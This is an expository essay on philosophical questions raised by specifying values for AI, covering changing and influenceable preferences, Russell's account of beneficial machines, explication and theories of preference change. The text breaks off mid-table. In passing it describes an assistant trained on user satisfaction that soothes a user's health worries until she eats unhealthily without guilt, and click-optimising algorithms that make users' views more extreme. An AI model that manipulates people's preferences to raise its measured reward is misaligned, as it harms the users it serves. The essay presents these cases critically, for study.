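# Philosophical questions in specifying values for AI: changing preferences, benefit and intelligence

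## Why does specifying values for AI raise philosophical questions?

Specifying values for an AI system means deciding what it should aim at. Engineers who build a system that acts, such as a robot or a chatbot that can place orders, have to give it some standard for ranking actions. Many researchers want that standard to come from people, and they often describe a beneficial system as one that acts intelligently to satisfy human preferences. Philosophers and economists were arguing about preference, benefit and intelligence long before computers existed. People can behave decently towards others without settling those arguments, but a programmer who writes down an objective has to choose an answer or let the training method determine one.

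*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an ordinary example of the difficulty. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget all that and help her order fast food. The assistant now has two clear instructions from the same person, and the first was to refuse requests like the second.

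### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a comparative attitude. Alice prefers soup to salad if she wants soup more than salad. Philosophers dispute whether this is a state of her mind or only a pattern in what she picks. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists calculate the expected utility of a choice by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

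Suppose Alice is choosing between two lunches. A familiar salad has a utility of 6. A new lentil dish might be wonderful (utility 10, probability 0.7) or inedible (utility 0, probability 0.3), so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the lentils are the better choice. If an inedible lunch had a utility of −5 instead, the lentils' expected utility would fall to 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, and the salad would be the better choice. Alice ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so her utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

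In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces this way of thinking back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. Russell follows it through Antoine Arnauld's seventeenth-century rule of maximising expected value to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. The theorem concerns whether preferences are consistent and doesn't determine what anyone ought to want. It also applies to only one set of preferences at a time, so it doesn't help when a person's ranking this week contradicts last week's.

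Designers bring these ideas into machines through a reward function, a numerical score for what happens at each step. A policy is a rule that fixes what the machine does in every situation. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the machine tries out actions and a program adjusts its policy towards the one with the highest expected total reward:

E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ]

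Here each s is a state of the world, each a is an action, and R is the score for taking that action in one state and arriving in the next. A utility function describes wants that somebody already has. Somebody has to write the reward function, or a program has to estimate it from people's choices and ratings, and it may not match those wants. The formula also uses the same R at every step, while Alice seems to need a different one for each of her two requests.

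### Two definitions with a word in common

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that AI researchers misapplied a sensible account of human intelligence, on which people are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Researchers defined machine intelligence in the same way. But machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them, and people are bad at this. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. A more capable machine does more damage if its objective is badly chosen. Russell therefore offers a different definition, on which machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives.

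Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, turns this into three principles for building machines:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from what people do.

He takes "what people do" broadly. In *If We Succeed* it includes commands, permissions, inaction and even the social structures people live in.

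Both of Russell's definitions depend on the word "objectives", so if we are unsure what a person's objectives are, we are also unsure how intelligent the person is and how beneficial the machine is. Russell warns that when a chess player blunders into a lost position, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose. If we infer objectives from actions in this way, nobody is ever unintelligent, because every action achieves the objective it reveals, and a beneficial machine would help the player lose faster. To call the move a mistake, we need some other way to determine what the player wanted.

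Defining "beneficial" by people's objectives is also difficult because those objectives can change. Social media companies use algorithms to pick the posts that users are likely to click on. Russell argues that such an algorithm can raise its score by making users' political views more extreme, since people with more extreme views click more predictably. If it does, it harms users by the objectives they had beforehand but may benefit them by the objectives they have afterwards. The definition doesn't specify which objectives to use.

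Russell describes "objectives" more technically as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery assigns a probability to each of several possible outcomes, and a complete future is everything that happens from now on. On this reading, Alice's two requests are evidence about how she ranks complete futures, rather than preferences of this kind themselves. This helps somewhat, because she might rank a life with good health and a burger on Fridays above a life of only salad, in which case her requests conflict less than they seem to. But Alice has probably never ranked complete futures, and if she did so on Monday and again on Friday, the two rankings might differ.

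Russell recognises this problem and leaves it open, asking whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. In his Science Focus article *How to make AI that works, for us*, he adds a conflict that can arise without years passing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that the self who lives through an experience and the self who remembers it disagree about how good it was. Russell's second principle, the machine's uncertainty, does not remove the problem, because the assistant could know exactly what Alice wanted at every moment and still not know which want to act on.

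### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The word "objectives" seems to need what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one that can take over its role in some theory. Carnap described the method most fully in 1950. Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that one first says informally which use of the word one has in mind, with clear cases of what it covers and what it leaves out, and then lays down explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap's stock example is *fish*. The everyday concept once included whales, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower one, roughly that of a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which served biological theory better.

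Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other well-defined concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it is useful for stating many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** this matters only for choosing between candidates that do about equally well on the rest.

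These criteria are all matters of degree, and Carnap did not think that any replacement could be the one correct answer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies the criteria to six definitions of intelligence and illustrates why similarity is one of them. A definition of intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres might do well on the other criteria, but it would describe running ability instead of intelligence.

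Explication can also show that one word covers two concepts. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, so that P(H | E) lies above some threshold, or that the evidence has made it more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a disease from 1 per cent to 20 per cent supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still probably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, recounts how Carl Hempel combined plausible assumptions about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap explained that some of the assumptions concerned high probability and others concerned raised probability. "Benefit" may also cover two concepts. People use it both for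 giving Alice what she asks for and for making her life go better, and a designer who does not separate these can switch between them without noticing.

Peter Strawson objected that explication, Carnap's method of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when it is removed. This reply seems good enough for zoology, since whales are unaffected when biologists reclassify them. Strawson's worry has more force when the new concept is a machine's objective. If a designer replaces "what is good for Alice" with "the rating Alice gives after each meal", the assistant pursues high ratings even when the meals that earn them are not good for her. An objective therefore has to stay closer to the original concept than Carnap required,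 since he accepted large differences where the new concept was useful in theory. He also allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version, which is a problem for anyone who needs a reward function.

### What Alice's programmer has to decide

Some of the programmer's questions are empirical and can be answered by observation, such as whether Alice usually regrets a takeaway the next morning, or how much one burger a fortnight would affect her condition. Others belong to engineering, such as whether the assistant can keep an instruction in force for months, or recognise an unhealthy dish under an unfamiliar name. Answering all of these would still leave the conceptual question of whether Alice has changed her preference or still has the old one and is failing to act on it. The answer depends on what we count as a preference. More data about Alice will not settle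 that alone, although data can show that a proposed concept is useless. There is usually also a question of value, because deciding which want counts is partly deciding how to treat her.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) similarly distinguishes between conceptual clarity, scientific understanding and reliable performance in practice. He argues that performance has come first in modern deep learning. He also attributes much of the disagreement over whether current systems are intelligent to people using the word "intelligent" to mean different things.

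To specify preference, the programmer must decide whether a later request cancels an earlier one. If the assistant always follows the newest instruction, Alice's first request was pointless, since she asked only that it refuse certain later requests. If it always follows the first instruction, it will hold her to it even after her doctor has cleared her, or after she has thought hard and decided she would rather enjoy her food. A compromise, such as waiting a day or asking for her reasons, still needs a test for whether a change of mind is genuine.

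Specifying values also requires deciding what counts as benefit. Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant whose developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up routinely eating unhealthy food without guilt, and she really is satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might have found this horrifying. Yet the assistant had not malfunctioned, since it increased satisfaction, the measure of benefit its developers had chosen.

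That assistant was also highly competent by Russell's definition of machine intelligence, because it found an effective way to achieve its objective. Someone who calls it stupid must mean that it lacks another ability, perhaps the ability to understand what Alice was trying to do. The programmer has to choose which of these abilities to test. An assistant could pass a test of skill at ordering food without ever noticing the conflict between the two requests.

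Researchers who evaluate chatbots already make choices of this sort. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a rubric for grading conversations in which a user's immediate preference conflicts with their long-term goal. The grader compares each reply with the chatbot's first one and looks for signs of giving in, such as easier alternatives that undermine the goal. An assistant that ordered Alice's burger would count as having given in, which may be the right verdict in most conversations. But the user wants both things, and the rubric's designers decided which one good advice should serve when they labelled one a goal and the other a preference.

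### Who asked philosophers for help

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, suggested that few philosophers worked on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) partly because they did not know which problems they could work on. Dai's list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, included decision theory, the ethics of infinite universes, how to distribute AI's benefits fairly, how to aggregate different users' preferences, and the nature of philosophical reasoning. Six years later Dai had heard from a few philosophers who found the list helpful, but knew of no concrete follow-up.

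One reader replied in 2019 with a list that hardly overlapped with Dai's. It began with agency, goal-directed behaviour and their relation to intelligence, all concepts the reader thought crucial but still very vague. The reader proposed building on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Dai was unsure that philosophers had much to add there. The reader answered that definitions in terms of utility functions "just aren't very helpful" and that philosophers were best suited to work out what treating something as a rational agent means. This puzzled Dai, to whom defining a rational agent by its utility function seemed both appealing in theory and useful in practice, with the whole of economics as evidence.

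Alice's case partly supports the reader's view. One could fit one utility function to her behaviour on Monday and another to her behaviour on Friday. One could also write a single function that ranks a life in which she makes both requests highest, and so count her as consistent. The assistant would still not know whether to place the order. However, neither list includes the case of a single person whose preferences change, since Dai's question about combining preferences concerns several users.

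## What is a preference, and when has one changed?

Behaviourists about preference hold that a preference is only a pattern of choice, and mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that causes choices. They can disagree about whether Alice's preference changed between her two requests.

### Patterns of choice and states of mind

Most economists have been behaviourists. On their theory of revealed preference, Alice strictly prefers salad to burgers if and only if she never picks a burger when she could have had a salad. The theory's main attraction is that we can observe people's choices but can't directly observe what they want. An economist forecasting demand for burgers may not need to know what goes on in customers' minds.

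This definition makes it hard to say when a preference has changed. If we pool all of Alice's lunches, a single burger shows that she never strictly preferred salad. A behaviourist can treat each week separately and say that her preference changed when her choices did, but then changing her mind is no different from giving in to a craving.

*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2024) gives two arguments for the mentalist view. First, if "Rory prefers Bowie" only redescribes the fact that Rory plays Bowie, it cannot explain why she plays him, yet people give explanations of this kind all the time. Second, being able to predict and explain what Rory does by attributing preferences to her is a good reason to think she has them. A behaviourist could reply that useful fictions also predict well. Preferences about things nobody can choose are harder for a behaviourist to account for. The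 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* mentions the outcomes of lotteries, where a ticket holder wants her own number to be drawn but cannot choose which number is.

Mentalists disagree about which state of mind a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks it is an all-things-considered judgement, while others tie it more closely to a disposition to choose. On Hausman's view, Alice may still have preferred healthy food when she ordered the burger and failed to act on that preference, whereas if a preference is a disposition, she may have preferred the burger by then.

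### New information and new wants

Suppose someone holds out two lottery tickets and lets you take one. You don't care which, until you learn that the one in their left hand has won. You now prefer that ticket, but you wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference *derived* if it is based on another preference together with beliefs, and *fundamental* if it is based on no other preference. Your preference for the left ticket is derived, and a new belief was enough to produce it.

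They contrast this with an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone they love and loses all interest in social events. This change also begins with information, but it is fundamental because the news alters what the person wants without going through any more basic preference or giving them a reason to think less of parties. To classify a change, an assistant would therefore do better to ask what would happen if the news turned out to be false than to check only whether the user has recently learned something. The lottery player would go back to not caring which ticket to take, whereas the outgoing person might still have no interest in parties.

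Two people can also share two preferences but derive them in opposite orders. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it. Another wants to do good because he wants to obey God. If both lost their faith, only his wish to do good would lose its basis.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences are fundamental, meaning that they rest on no other preference. If every preference rested on another, the chain would have to go on forever or loop back on itself. A human brain cannot store infinitely many preferences, and a loop seems to justify nothing. For example, someone might prefer philosophy to finance because she values thought over money, and value thought over money because she prefers philosophy to finance. People also seem to run out of reasons for their ordinary tastes quickly. A woman who prefers the smell of old books to perfume may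 trace this to her childhood reading, but that reading is a cause of her preference, not another preference that supports it.

The decision theorist Richard Bradley doubts that there are preferences that nothing we learn could change. In a passage that Strohmaier and Messerli quote, he points out that we would not want wealth, beauty or health if they aroused so much envy that others tried to kill us, and that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli can accept this, because a fundamental preference in their sense may well change when we learn something, as in the case of the letter. Bradley's examples are a problem for their view only if every preference already rests on others. They acknowledge that the philosopher Gilbert Harman is more tolerant of circular justification, so their argument against loops is not decisive. But even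 if preferences form a network with no foundation, a change can start with a desire or with a belief, and Alice's assistant mostly needs to tell these two cases apart.

### Could tastes be stable after all?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that we treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker suppose that people ultimately want more basic "commodities", which they produce from the goods they buy, using their own time and skill. A commodity has no market price, but it costs something to produce, and this cost can change with experience. For example, people who listen to a lot of music get better at appreciating it, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to. Appreciation therefore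 costs them less to produce, and they consume more of it without any change in taste.

Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces how much of it later doses produce. Suppose that a dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and, after months of use, only 5. Someone who used to take one dose and now settles for 8 units needs 1.6 doses. Their heroin use has risen by 60 per cent and their euphoria has fallen by a fifth, with no change in taste. Heroin use rises in this way only if the demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people give up little of it when each unit takes more heroin to produce. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax on a harmfully addictive drug would do little to reduce how much of it addicts use.

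They explain fashion similarly. People who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and would not wear them now may have wanted social distinction throughout. To get it, people must adopt new things that others will soon approve of, so their clothes have to keep changing. This would explain why visible things that wear out quickly, such as clothes, have fashions and car pistons do not.

These are good explanations, but they do not show that tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker write that their thesis has no direct proof and that economists should judge it by how useful its results are. Models with changing tastes can often fit the same purchases, so we need other grounds for choosing between the two kinds of model. We have some in the case of heroin, because the drug acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, heavy use probably changes at least some of them. Strohmaier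 and Messerli make a similar argument about growing up and pregnancy. They also agree with Bradley that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Stigler and Becker's method is still a useful discipline, since it is easy to invent a new taste to explain each new behaviour.

A related strategy is to explain every apparent change of taste as the result of new information about more finely described outcomes. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, object that people who learn by the rules of probability must already have given some probability to whatever they discover, so they could never discover a possibility they hadn't considered. Such learning also rules possibilities out for good, which makes it hard to explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences. Dietrich and List's best example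 is a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that he would start to want wine once inside, even if he learned nothing new about it.

### Where decision theory puts the change

Decision theorists mostly work with one of two frameworks. Leonard Savage's separates acts, states of the world and consequences. Consequences have utilities, and acts have expected utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a university application. Being accepted after the effort of applying has a utility of 20, being rejected after that effort −10, and not applying 0. If the chance of acceptance is 40 per cent, the expected utility of applying is

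0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

so you should apply. Now suppose you learn that the chance is only 30 per cent. The sum becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and you should not. Alternatively, the chance stays at 40 per cent but a university place comes to matter less to you, with a utility of 10. The sum is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and again you should not apply. In Savage's framework, the change in probability produces a derived change of preference, while the change in the utility of a consequence is fundamental. Somebody who sees only that you did not apply cannot tell which of these happened.

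Savage's framework also excludes preferences about states of the world, so you cannot simply want the university to be willing to take you. A consequence also cannot become more attractive because of the act that leads to it, unless we redescribe the whole decision.

Richard Jeffrey's framework drops these divisions. Preferences are about propositions, which can describe acts, states or outcomes alike, and one function measures how much a person would welcome each proposition's being true. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the rule that connects these values:

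U(A) = U(A and S₁) × Cr(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × Cr(Sₙ given A)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the different ways things might turn out, and Cr is how probable the person thinks each is if A is true. The value of A is an average over the ways A could come true. No kind of proposition is basic in this scheme, so nothing in the mathematics marks a preference as fundamental, which fits Bradley's doubts. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) compares a model in which only information changes, another in which people's prior beliefs can change as well, and a third in which their desires can also change. Strohmaier and Messerli use Jeffrey's framework too, but hold that facts about a person's mind determine which preferences are fundamental.

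### Changing what matters at the moment

Neither framework explains why a desire changes. Dietrich and List suggest that it happens when different properties of the options come to motivate us. They call these properties "motivationally salient" and leave it to psychologists to say whether salience is a matter of attention, emotion or something else. Each person also has a weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties, which stays the same. If M is the set of properties that are salient at the moment, then

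x is at least as preferred as y if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ is the weighing relation.

Their example closely fits Alice's case. Someone choosing between cakes ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. She prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy when both properties are salient, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness is salient. Perhaps Alice had her health in mind when she made the first request and only taste when she made the second. If so, and if salience is a matter of attention, her assistant might restore the earlier preference just by mentioning her health.

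Dietrich and List argue that their model, which could seem flexible enough to fit any behaviour, makes testable predictions once we add assumptions about salience. If at most three properties can be salient at a time, for example, nobody can sort options into more than 2³ = 8 ranks. A more serious limitation is that the weighing relation never changes. Suppose a student's weighing relation ranks every combination of properties that includes "lots of mathematics" below having no salient properties. In this model she can never come to prefer a mathematical course to one without mathematics, though people do acquire such tastes. Strohmaier and Messerli add that the weighing relation is itself very like a preference, so only derived preferences change in the model. Dietrich and List accept that the relation could be read as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them.

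Strohmaier and Messerli also separate how strong a preference is from how robust it is. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both have always known they would see a patient die, but when it happens, Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine. Most people would make little effort to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but only something like conversion to a religion of poverty would reverse that preference. A fickle lover's preference is strong but may be gone in two days. So how urgently Alice asks for a burger is a poor guide to how long she will go on wanting burgers.

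### Which patient should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral choices shift over a couple of weeks. They asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years of life to be gained, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognise them.

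The results come from the 404 people, out of 1,410 who took part, who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Someone who finished all five sessions saw each repeated comparison ten times. If she chose patient A eight times and patient B twice, her answers were 20 per cent unstable. Average instability ranged from about 6 to about 20 per cent across comparisons, and was lowest when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. People's answers were also less stable when they found a comparison difficult, took more features into account or spent longer answering, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

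Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of this disagreement may come from the method, because sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, and a person who answers erratically will seem to have new weights in each session.

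Next the researchers divided participants at the median on both measures and trained AI models to predict their choices. Models trained on each person's own data had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with unstable answers and unstable weights than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. The gap was 5 points for a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model predicted every group less accurately than the individual models did. A high error rate alone does not show that anyone's preferences changed, because random answers are also hard to predict. But for the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions that the researchers trained on. This is better evidence of change, because steady noise would not make a model's predictions get worse over time.

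### One record, several explanations

Suppose a participant gives the kidney to patient A in the first two sessions and to patient B in the last two. A drank less before falling ill, and B would gain more years of life. The participant may have found the choice nearly even and answered more or less at random. An AI system that learns from these answers should then pool them all and not read much into the order. But perhaps the participant got tired and began to look only at years of life, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. Or the participant may have concluded that past drinking should not count against anyone. That is a real change of mind, and a system that averaged it away would misrepresent what the participant now thinks. (Whether later preferences should always take precedence is a separate question.)

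Keswani and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their own data. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps to save effort, or perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about, as people often do while choosing. Those with unstable answers kept using many features. A system should keep asking them questions if they had not yet formed a view, but if they preferred to think through each case afresh, it could follow their current views and point out where their answers conflict.

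The researchers conclude that systems need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. A designer who accepts this has given up strict behaviourism, since the same choices now call for different responses depending on the reasons behind them. The reasons people give are also fallible evidence. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions to rate how important each feature was to them, and found differences between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices.

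## When a person's preferences change, which ones should count?

Even if Alice's assistant could tell that she really had changed her mind about food, it would still have to decide whether to act on her old preference or her new one. Philosophers mostly discuss this as a problem about choosing for oneself, and ask which of my wants should guide me now if I expect to want different things later.

### The Russian's promise

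The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and says that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and when he inherits the land, he asks her to revoke the document.

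Parfit approves when the wife refuses. His reason comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argues that a chain of overlapping psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, makes someone the same person over time. I have many such connections to myself tomorrow and far fewer to myself in forty years. Where the connections have become weak, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so only he could release her from it, and he is gone, much as if he had died.

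If she consents instead, she treats her husband as one person throughout, who can release her from her promise to him just as he can change any other plan. Someone who accepts this view of persons might still want her to refuse because the peasants need the land. But that reason depends on the merits of socialism, and would not support her refusal if a young miser had made her promise to protect his fortune from his later generosity.

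Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's verdict conflicts with his own principles. If one self cannot bind another by a promise, the young man has no right to sign away land that his later self will inherit. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so her younger self's promise and her marriage vows may no longer bind her. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him, so he keeps some right to release her from it. These objections are strong against a clean division into selves, but less so against Parfit's underlying idea that connections between selves weaken by degrees. That idea suggests that an earlier self's wishes might count without settling the matter.

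### Choosing what you cannot yet imagine

The Russian has a fairly good idea of what he is trying to prevent. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices in which we don't have even that. Her examples include becoming a parent, a soldier, a doctor or, if we could, a vampire (listed in Bykvist's 2015 review of the book).

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, you must assign a value to each outcome. When you are choosing how to live, that value depends on what living that way would be like for you.
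2. You cannot know what some experiences are like until you have had them.
3. So you cannot assign values to the outcomes that involve these experiences before you choose.
4. Some of these experiences also change what you value. Even if you could forecast your new life accurately, you would not know whether to judge it by your present values or your new ones.

Paul concludes that we can make such choices rationally if we value discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out well or badly, but not by comparing how good the resulting lives would be.

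The first premise is doubtful as a general claim, because people also have children or join armies out of duty, faith or love. The third premise may not follow from the second, since someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know what it is like but can be confident that it is bad. The fourth premise does not depend on ignorance. A woman who grew up among large families may know well what parenthood would be like and how it would change her, and still not know which of her preferences to follow. Paul's appeal to discovery does not settle this, since how much she values discovery may also change.

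### The preferences you have now, or the ones you will have

The simplest answer is to follow your present preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) tests this answer on two offers from pension schemes. Fernando's scheme will give a tenth of his pension to effective charities if he makes a binding commitment now. He wants to do this, but knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Erik's scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety.

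Following present preferences seems defensible for Fernando and silly for Erik. A natural explanation is that Erik wants enjoyment at both ages, and only what he enjoys changes. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because then he would eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because he talks about a change in what tastes good as if it were a change in what matters. Stigler and Becker explained all changes of taste as changes in what satisfies the same underlying wants. But Fernando expects to care about different things. He does not value charity as a means to some satisfaction that his children will later provide more efficiently.

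Parfit argues that it is not necessarily irrational to care less about your distant future self, because one reason to care about that self is your psychological connection to it, and that connection will be weaker. So a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, is not necessarily irrational. But Parfit thinks the boy acts wrongly, just as people do when they impose such risks on others. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves. Acting only on present preferences can therefore be unfair to the person who has to live with the results, even if it is rational.

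We could follow only the preferences we will have when the effects arrive, but Pettigrew objects that this pays too little attention to what we value now. In another of his examples, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her well. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would probably make her more conformist, and it would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. If only later preferences count, she should join the police. But someone who would accept any change in her values for a slightly better fit hardly seems to hold those values.

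People can also come to approve of a plainly bad choice they made. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, so she should wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange them for any other, and so she will be glad she didn't wait. She would presumably be just as glad of the child she had after waiting, so she can't use her future gladness to decide between the two.

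How long the new preference lasts seems to matter too. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone at work who prefers five minutes on social media to none, and none to thirty. Once he has logged on, he most prefers thirty minutes, but when he logs off his original ranking returns. Most of us side with the ranking he has before and after. We are less ready to side with the preferences a new parent had before having a child, because the parent's new preferences will last.

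If he predicts that he won't log off, he can stay away, which gives him his second choice. He can also install an app that ends the session after five minutes, much as the Russian used a legal document. Or he can make a plan and stick to it. But Pettigrew notes that if you had made a plan for your whole life, a rule of always sticking to the plan you once thought best would stop you from ever acting on new preferences.

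### Preferences about preferences

Some people wish they had different preferences. Alice, for example, might order the burger while wishing she didn't want it. Giang values seriousness in everything and sees no value in frivolity, but he wishes he were a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. If he spends more time with her, his preferences will move towards hers. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to the rule that in such cases we should follow our preferences about what to prefer (higher-order preferences). Under that rule, Giang should see more of Gail.

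Pettigrew accepts this result for Giang but thinks the rule fails elsewhere, because higher-order preferences often change along with lower-order ones. A man who prefers to remain childless may approve of that preference now, and if he becomes a father he may approve just as much of preferring fatherhood. Appealing to a third level of preferences would raise the same question. Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order preferences deserve priority. When Giang's two levels conflict, he could resolve the conflict by becoming less serious or by no longer wishing to be less serious.

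In a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that higher-order preferences deserved more than the three pages they get. Higher-order preferences are often more considered than cravings, and a defender could cite this in their favor, but it is a reason to prefer considered wants at any level. Someone might think hard about wanting children and barely at all about wishing to be a different sort of person.

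### Is there one correct utility function?

On another view, there is one objectively correct utility function, and our values change because our opinions about it change. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to be a physicist. On this view, she used to think that a life in music was objectively very valuable and no longer does. Her own utility for an outcome o is an average over the functions that might be correct, which we can write as OU₁, OU₂ and so on:

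U(o) = P(OU₁ is correct) × OU₁(o) + P(OU₂ is correct) × OU₂(o) + …

This makes some cases easy. Effie, who is 20, is wondering whether to join the army. She thinks a military career is equally likely to have an objective value of 9 or 1, while civilian life has a value of 5 either way. Enlisting therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so she is indifferent. She expects to be 90 per cent sure of one answer by the age of 30, but she has no idea which. The expected value of enlisting will then be either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average of these is 5, the same as its expected value now. She does not have to choose between her present and future values, because her present uncertainty already takes account of both.

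Fernando's case is different because he knows how his opinion will change. If he expects to learn something about the value of giving to one's children, he should change his mind now. If he expects his opinion to change without learning anything, he can ignore his future opinion, just as someone who has taken magic mushrooms can ignore the prediction that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in space.

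Pettigrew adds the example of Franklin, who favours health charities, expects to favour education charities when he retires, and considers both views and the change from one to the other reasonable. Neither opinion is mistaken or better informed than the other, so Franklin still has to decide which to use. The theory also requires a single correct answer to how much Aneri should value conformity. Pettigrew finds this kind of objectivism implausible, and many people who believe in objective moral truths would probably agree with him about careers.

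### When the choice determines who will judge it

Fernando and Franklin expect their preferences to change no matter what they choose. In other cases, the choice determines what the person will later prefer. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines that if you marry you will prefer being unmarried, and if you stay unmarried you will prefer being married. You cannot follow the advice "Do what you will later prefer" in this case, because you will prefer the other option whichever you choose.

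Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, represents such cases with a grid. Each row gives the attitudes you would have if you led a certain life. Positive numbers mean that you favour a life, negative numbers that you disfavour it, and zero that you are indifferent. One of his grids fits the marriage case:

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
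| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay unmarried | 8 | 6 |

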